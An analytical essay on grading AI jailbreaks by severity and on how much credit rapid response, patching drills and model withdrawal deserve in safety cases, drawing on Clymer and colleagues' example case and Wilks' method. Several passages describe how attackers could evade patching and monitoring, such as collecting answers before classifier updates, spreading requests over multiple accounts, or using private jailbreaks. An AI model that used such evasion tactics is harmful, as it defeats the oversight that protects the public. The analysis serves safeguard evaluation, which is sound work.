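A single deadline for all jailbreaks would make poor use of engineers' time, though it would be easy to enforce. Suppose ten reports arrive together and a team can repair one jailbreak a day. One jailbreak allows $1 million of damage a day, and the other nine each allow $1,000 a day. Repairing the serious one first instead of last prevents $9 million of damage. The nine minor ones each wait a day longer, which adds $9,000 of damage.

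Ranking jailbreaks by severity also protects honest users, because a developer that knows a jailbreak is minor can leave it alone instead of adding another classifier that blocks ordinary programming work. A shared scale might have narrowed the dispute over Fable 5.

Anthropic's proposal for grading jailbreaks is explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have long used to rate software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Unlike a CVSS rating, which applies to a flaw in a particular piece of code, a jailbreak's grade changes whenever another company releases a better model.

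This moving baseline can weaken the pressure on companies to fix jailbreaks. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models and the same jailbreak works on both. Each company can point out that attackers could get the same help from the other's model, so each scores the jailbreak's capability gain as zero. Fixing only one model would indeed achieve little, but the public would be safer if both companies fixed theirs. An assessor could avoid this problem by comparing what attackers can do with the jailbreak to what they could do if all the models it works on were fixed.

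### Who decides the grade, and when

A developer that grades its own failures has an incentive to grade them low. Anthropic's draft forbids lowering the final grade below the sum of the scores, but this offers little protection if the developer also chooses the scores. In the example of the forged contract, scoring capability gain as 0 instead of 2 would end the assessment at once. An honest assessor could also score it 0 by comparing the jailbroken model with the wrong tools.

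Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* objects to Anthropic trying to write rules for its whole industry, but agrees with the company that the Fable 5 bypass was minor. More companies back the Forum's version, but the Forum's members develop the models it will be used to grade. Anthropic says governments should eventually put common rules into law and apply them equally to all leading developers.

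Even an independent assessor can misjudge a weakness at first, as CAISI's staff did with the flaws in ChatGPT agent. A jailbreak can also become more useful within days. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), which cites Anthropic's report on its model Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of the model within hours that worked in single exchanges. Within days, the institute had extended it to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. An assessor who graded only the first version would have underestimated how useful the jailbreak could become.

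The most likely grade is therefore a poor guide to how fast a developer should act. Suppose that staff give a new jailbreak a 90% chance of being minor, with $1,000 of damage a day, and a 10% chance of being critical, with $1 million a day. The expected damage is

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900

per day, and over 99% of it comes from the less likely possibility. A developer that waits to confirm the severity before it restricts anything, as Anthropic's promise allows, accepts this expected damage for every day that confirmation takes.

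The developer could restrict some requests while its staff investigate a report, since withdrawing the model every time would be too costly. For the forged contract, it could block requests from unverified customers that cite an authorised security test. It could lift the block after a day or two if the jailbreak turned out to be harmless, though some honest security testers would lose a day's work.

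## What a safety case would have to demonstrate

No law or industry scale sets a deadline for repairing a safeguard, so each developer has to choose its own. A developer that relies partly on rapid response to justify releasing a model has to show that its deadline is short enough to prevent serious harm and that its staff will meet it. Clymer and colleagues argue for both in their example safety case, but their support for the deadline being short enough is much stronger than their support for staff meeting it.

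### The claims that rest on response

The main claim of the example is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected large-scale harm above a threshold. The table lists the supporting claims that depend on what the developer does after release.

| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month | The developer's own written policies |
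| Safeguard tests give a cautious forecast of risk over the next month | Red-team results and expert judgement |
| The safeguards in the test, including patching, protect no better than the real ones | Expert judgement that a novice can't use more than three answers a day |
| The uplift model gives an upper limit on risk for at least a month after the safeguards suddenly fail | Simulation, with experts judging its assumptions |
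| The forecast for the next month is below the threshold | The current estimate |

A universal jailbreak could appear at any time, so a low estimate of today's risk is not enough. The developer has to assume that its safeguards fail today and calculate how far risk could rise within a month. If that level is below the threshold and the developer always fixes such failures within a month, risk stays below it.

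In the earlier invented example, risk was normally 0.8 successful attacks a year, the threshold was 1.2, and a lasting jailbreak raised risk steadily to 2.0 over nine months. One month after the jailbreak appeared, risk would be about 0.93, which is under the threshold, so the argument works. If publicity also doubled the number of attempts, risk after one month would be about 1.16, still just under the threshold.

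However, a one-month forecast allows no time to notice the jailbreak. If the developer takes six weeks to notice it and another month to correct the deployment, risk in the publicity example reaches about 1.69. A cautious forecast therefore has to cover both periods.

Clymer and colleagues try to shorten the time it takes to notice a jailbreak by having the red team work continuously after release. Its members can spend months on an attack, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the black market. The developer also buys any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice might pay. This works for jailbreaks that are on sale or that the red team can find, but it may miss private ones.

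The claim that the developer corrects problems within a month has the weakest support, because a written policy shows only what the developer intends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, makes the general point that intending to comply is not the same as complying. Clymer and colleagues recommend practice drills, but their safety case does not require the drill results as evidence.

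### When the month begins

The paper gives two versions of the one-month claim. In the summary, the month starts when the developer identifies risk *increasing towards* the threshold, but in the full safety case it starts when the developer identifies risk *above* the threshold.

In the invented example, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. If the developer starts counting the month it has to respond from then, it can finish as late as four months after the jailbreak appears, when risk has reached 1.33. If publicity has doubled the number of attempts, risk crosses the threshold after 34 days and reaches about 1.56 by the end of the month allowed for the response. In both cases the developer has met its deadline, but the main claim of its safety case has become false.

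The researchers probably intended the earlier start. Under their policy, the developer must act when an evaluation predicts that risk *will* exceed the threshold, which fits the one-month forecast. But a footnote describes the month as the time needed to notice a risk as well as to reduce it. A real safety case would need a single starting point, preferably the first forecast above the threshold, because a developer that could choose during an emergency would have a commercial reason to choose the later start.

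### How the example tests patching

The hypothetical developer updates its classifiers every 24 hours, and a test can't easily reproduce those updates. A red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could get every request on the test list answered in one afternoon, before the first update, so the test would show almost no benefit from patching. According to the paper's experts, a real novice would use only three answers that day and would face an updated classifier the next.

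During the test, the developer therefore updates the classifiers after 24 hours or once a tester gets three requests answered, whichever comes first. A fast tester then gets about as much from one jailbreak as the novice would.

Testers may find too few jailbreaks for the developer to learn much about how well patching works. The developer can then edit one tester's jailbreak into, say, ten variants and give each to a different tester. Each tester continues as if they had found the variant themselves, so one discovery provides ten observations of how well patching works.

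Those ten observations contain less information than ten separate jailbreaks would, because a patch that stops one variant will probably stop its relatives. If the results for any two variants have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent observations is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 1.8. The variants give a steadier estimate of how well the developer patches that jailbreak, but they can't show how well the developer would handle a different technique.

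The test could also make detection look better than it is. Testers submit their answers for grading, so the developer knows about every success, which it wouldn't with real attackers. If the developer builds its patches from these submissions, it is measuring how well patching works when all misuse is detected. In a more realistic test, the developer would patch only jailbreaks that its monitoring flags or that it learns about through channels it will have after release.

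### If attackers can use more than three answers a day

The test assumes that attackers gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests a day. An attacker who saves answers for later breaks that assumption, and the test then overestimates the value of patching.

Suppose a project needs 60 answers, finding a jailbreak takes 30 hours, and each patch completely blocks the jailbreak it was built for. A tester who gets three answers before each update needs 20 jailbreaks, or 600 hours of work. An attacker who collects all 60 answers before the first update needs one jailbreak and 30 hours, so the test overstates the time needed to evade the safeguards by a factor of 20.

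Clymer and colleagues call the more frequent updates a conservative change because their experts accept the limit of three. Without that limit, the updates make the test less conservative. A developer could correct this by raising the number of answers that triggers an update. If a real attacker could collect 60 useful answers in a day, testers should also get 60 before the classifiers change. The test would then accurately give patching much less credit.

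### Five things to measure

A safety case that relies on response would need evidence on at least five points.

| What the developer has to show | Measure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| It notices successful misuse | Share of planted attacks noticed in time, reported separately for novices and experts | Red teamers run realistic projects from ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring staff |
| Its slow responses are still fast enough | The time within which 95% of responses end in a checked fix | Unannounced drills |
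| The fix blocks variants the developer has not seen | Attack success rate of new variants after the fix | New testers attack the repaired system and adapt to its replies |
| One attacker can't collect much before being stopped | Number of harmful answers one person obtains | Testers receive a working jailbreak and collect as many answers as they can |
| Somebody can and will withdraw the model | Time from an agreed trigger to shutdown on every route | Rehearsals that include the managers who make the decision |

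The average response time can hide the most dangerous cases. If a developer repairs 19 jailbreaks in one day each and a twentieth in 60 days, the average is just under four days, but the slow repair accounts for 76% of the total time that attackers had a working jailbreak. Slow repairs are also likely to be the difficult ones, as when Sangfor tried and failed to block an attack in a language with little training data. A safety case should therefore state the time within which nearly all repairs are finished, and what the developer does about the rest.

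To measure how well a patch generalises, the developer needs testers who did not supply the examples used to make it. These testers should be free to change their attacks after each failure, since adaptive attacks have done much better than prepared prompts in published tests.

A cap on what one person can extract would make the assumption about daily requests less important. The developer would make it hard to get more than three answers, rather than arguing that an attacker has no use for more. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes one way to do this. When an agent behaves suspiciously, the system pauses its ability to act, requires a person's approval and cancels its temporary credentials, while keeping a record for investigators. A chat product could similarly limit an account's access to a dangerous subject before anyone has confirmed a jailbreak. The test has to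 count answers per person, because a cap of 20 answers per account would let someone with five accounts get 100.

If no fix works, the developer's last resort is to withdraw the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a hazard may go unaddressed if those who detect it have no authority to intervene. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 quickly, but only under a government order. A safety case would therefore need to state who can order a withdrawal without the government's involvement, what evidence would trigger it, and how long it would take to close access through cloud partners. A rehearsal can test the technical steps and whether that person can be reached at night, but it is much weaker evidence that managers would accept the loss of revenue in a real emergency.

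Because small failure rates add up, the developer has to set its targets for detection, response time and patching together. If the three are independent, each would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time for the response to work in 90% of cases.

### Fifty-nine drills without a missed deadline

A developer might claim that at least 95% of its responses will meet a 48-hour deadline. If the true share were exactly 95%, and the drills were independent, the chance of meeting the deadline in 59 drills out of 59 would be

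0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

If the true share were lower, a perfect record would be even less likely. So 59 drills without a miss support the claim at 95% confidence. With 58 drills, the chance of a perfect record is 5.1%, just above the 5% limit. The table gives the number of drills needed for other claims at the same confidence.

| Share of responses that meet the deadline | Drills needed with no misses | Drills needed with one miss |
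|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The same numbers apply to planted attacks. For instance, if a developer plants 29 independent attacks and its staff notice all of them in time, it can claim at least 90% coverage of similar attacks.

Engineers use this arithmetic and call it Wilks' method. *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks' method*, from the documentation for the statistics program OpenTURNS, shows how to use the highest of 59 results as an upper limit for the 95th percentile. A developer could therefore run 59 drills without choosing a deadline first. If the slowest took 70 hours, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of comparable responses finish within that time.

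Hallee and Metzroth (2017) say in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* that the nuclear industry commonly uses the 59-run version, which they found tends to set the limit well above the true 95th percentile. On average, the slowest of 59 drills is slower than about 98% of comparable responses. A developer that wants a less cautious limit can run more drills.

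A claim to meet the deadline at least 95% of the time still allows some failures. If the developer faces 40 jailbreaks in a year, it should expect to miss the deadline for up to two of them, so the safety case has to show that two long exposure windows are tolerable. The developer also has to count every drill, because a developer that meets the deadline exactly 95% of the time would pass all 59 drills in about one series out of 20, and could eventually report a perfect series by discarding the others.

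Running one drill a week would take more than a year, during which the developer might replace the model, the classifiers and many of the staff. Running five a week would take about 12 weeks. That is feasible before a major launch, but it would take up a lot of time for the engineers who also have to improve the safeguards.

### Why drills may differ from real attacks

The arithmetic applies only to real responses that are comparable to the drills. A drill often begins when an organiser gives staff a working jailbreak, so it leaves out the time needed to detect the jailbreak and any dispute about its severity. The organiser can use only known techniques, but the hardest real case may involve a new one. Staff who expect a drill may also respond faster than they would to an unexpected report at night.

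Real responses also affect one another. Several jailbreaks may appear in the same week, or a fault in the retraining software may delay every repair. 59 drills held while the software was working provide little evidence of how often such delays occur. The developer also won't learn how many honest users a new classifier would block if it never deploys the fix from a drill.

A developer can make drills more realistic by scheduling them at random, paying an outside firm to supply unfamiliar jailbreaks, and occasionally running two at once. Some drills should begin with a planted attack so that the measured response time includes detection. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately and together, because safeguards that work alone can fail when combined. For example, an automatic ban might stop a planted attacker before engineers see enough of the technique to build a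 fix.

Even realistic drills don't show how attackers will adapt. Once a developer publishes a 48-hour deadline, attackers may plan to collect everything they need in the first few hours. Drill results are therefore much better evidence about the developer's organisation than about how much harm a real attacker can do before the developer responds.

### Whether response should count at launch

The argument for counting response at launch is that users and attackers will face the whole system, including the people who repair it. Suppose two developers have identical classifiers, but one repairs jailbreaks in a day and the other takes three months. A launch decision based only on the classifiers would rate the two products equally safe, and neither developer would have a regulatory reason to build a response team before release. Clymer and colleagues already count account bans, which also take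 effect only after an attacker has started.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, allows for this kind of evidence. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering. It then lists its safeguards, documents evidence that they work and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. The institute also recommends showing this reasoning to outside reviewers.

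The institute sorts safeguards into three types. System safeguards stop people who are using a model from getting harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep attackers from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Rapid response belongs mainly to the last type. It can count towards a safety case at launch because the developer has to justify that its safeguards meet the requirements *and will continue to do so*. But there must be effective safeguards to maintain, so the principles support using rapid response to maintain safeguards much better than they support using it to replace proven robustness.

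Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since revised, made rapid remediation one of the requirements to be assessed before launch. Anthropic promised to deploy models with dangerous CBRN capabilities only after judging its safeguards robust to persistent attempts at misuse.

The argument against counting rapid response in a safety case is that the response hasn't happened yet. Testers can attack a classifier before launch, but a repair after launch will depend on whether the company still has the staff and is willing to interrupt service to paying customers. Drills reduce that uncertainty but can't remove it. If a company receives credit for promised repairs and later cuts the response team, the public is left with a model that was held to too low a standard.

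Rapid response may also help least against the most dangerous attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), monitoring and other external safeguards are an imperfect second line of defence, especially against attacks optimised to make them fail. An expert with a private jailbreak may defeat both the classifier and the monitoring meant to trigger a repair. The developer would then have relaxed its launch standard because of a response that never started.

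These objections rule out credit for a plan that exists only on paper, but not for measured performance. The developer could first release the model to a limited group of verified customers, run planted attacks and drills on the live system, and expand access only if the results meet its targets. This would provide evidence from the actual model and response team. The limited release would still need robust safeguards, because the developer would start with no response record for that system.

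### Keeping the safety case current

If a safety case relies on rapid response to justify releasing a model, the developer has to keep checking after release that the response still works. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for advanced AI focus too much on the decision to release. Engineers in older safety-critical industries also base their arguments on the careful decisions they made throughout design, development and operation. A safety case that covers nothing after release can't support a claim about what the developer will do then.

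*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the aviation, rail and nuclear industries keep using and revising a safety case for as long as the system operates. It recommends that AI developers specify when their safety case stops being valid and which events require them to reassess it. A developer relying on rapid response could limit its case to one model version on its own platform, with stored logs and drill results less than six months old. It would reassess the case after a model update, a missed deadline, a new access route through a cloud partner, or news that attackers are using a technique it has never tested.

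In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose linking each claim to measurements that continue after release. Developers would build the case with software that updates it from tests and monitoring, a government body or accredited third party would check it, and a registry would keep the approved versions. They also point out that when a company uses another firm's model, the model may change without notice, which would make earlier evidence unreliable.

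With such a link, one real failure can leave a claim unsupported. Suppose a developer completes 59 drills without a miss, then responds to 20 real jailbreaks, one of them late. With one miss in 79 responses, its confidence drops to about 91%. To support its 95% claim again, it would need 93 responses with only one miss, so it would have to meet the deadline in each of the next 14. Meanwhile, it would need to restrict access or find other evidence that risk is below the threshold.

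The developer should decide in advance what happens if the evidence no longer supports a claim in the safety case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes a process in which findings from operation can send a system back to earlier stages of assessment, and a written plan specifies when and how to take each step. If the plan doesn't cover unsupported claims, the product may stay online even after the updated safety case shows that the model is no longer safe enough.

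Other fields already use monitoring during operation to support safety arguments. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published research, describes an automotive system called SMIRK whose safety case includes a monitor for inputs unlike its training data. It also describes a programme that monitors medical-imaging AI at several healthcare facilities and has experts investigate problems. Unlike pedestrians or X-rays, people misusing a model may change their tactics to evade the monitor, so a misuse safety case needs tests against new attacks as well as routine measurements.

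### When response earns no credit

A developer should always repair jailbreaks, including those that its launch decision could not rely on its catching. But it should give response no credit in that decision under any of these conditions:

- **The harm comes too quickly.** A single answer is enough, or the attacker can finish before the fastest response the developer has demonstrated.
- **Attackers can collect the answers in advance.** They can get everything they need before detection, and no tested limit prevents it.
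- **The developer doesn't control every copy.** Attackers can run published or stolen weights on their own machines.
- **The developer can't detect the misuse.** Its monitoring does not cover the traffic, or it has never measured coverage with planted attacks.
- **The fix has only been tested on the reported prompt.** Nobody knows whether a reworded version still works.
- **Nobody has clear authority to withdraw the model.** A failed repair could then leave the jailbreak open indefinitely.
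- **The evidence is out of date.** The model, safeguards or response team have changed so much that earlier results no longer apply.

A developer may meet some of these conditions for only part of its service. If it can review its chat traffic but not the traffic of customers with zero-data-retention agreements, its safety case can count rapid response as a safeguard only for the chat product. The developer would need to give those customers stronger real-time safeguards or a less capable model.
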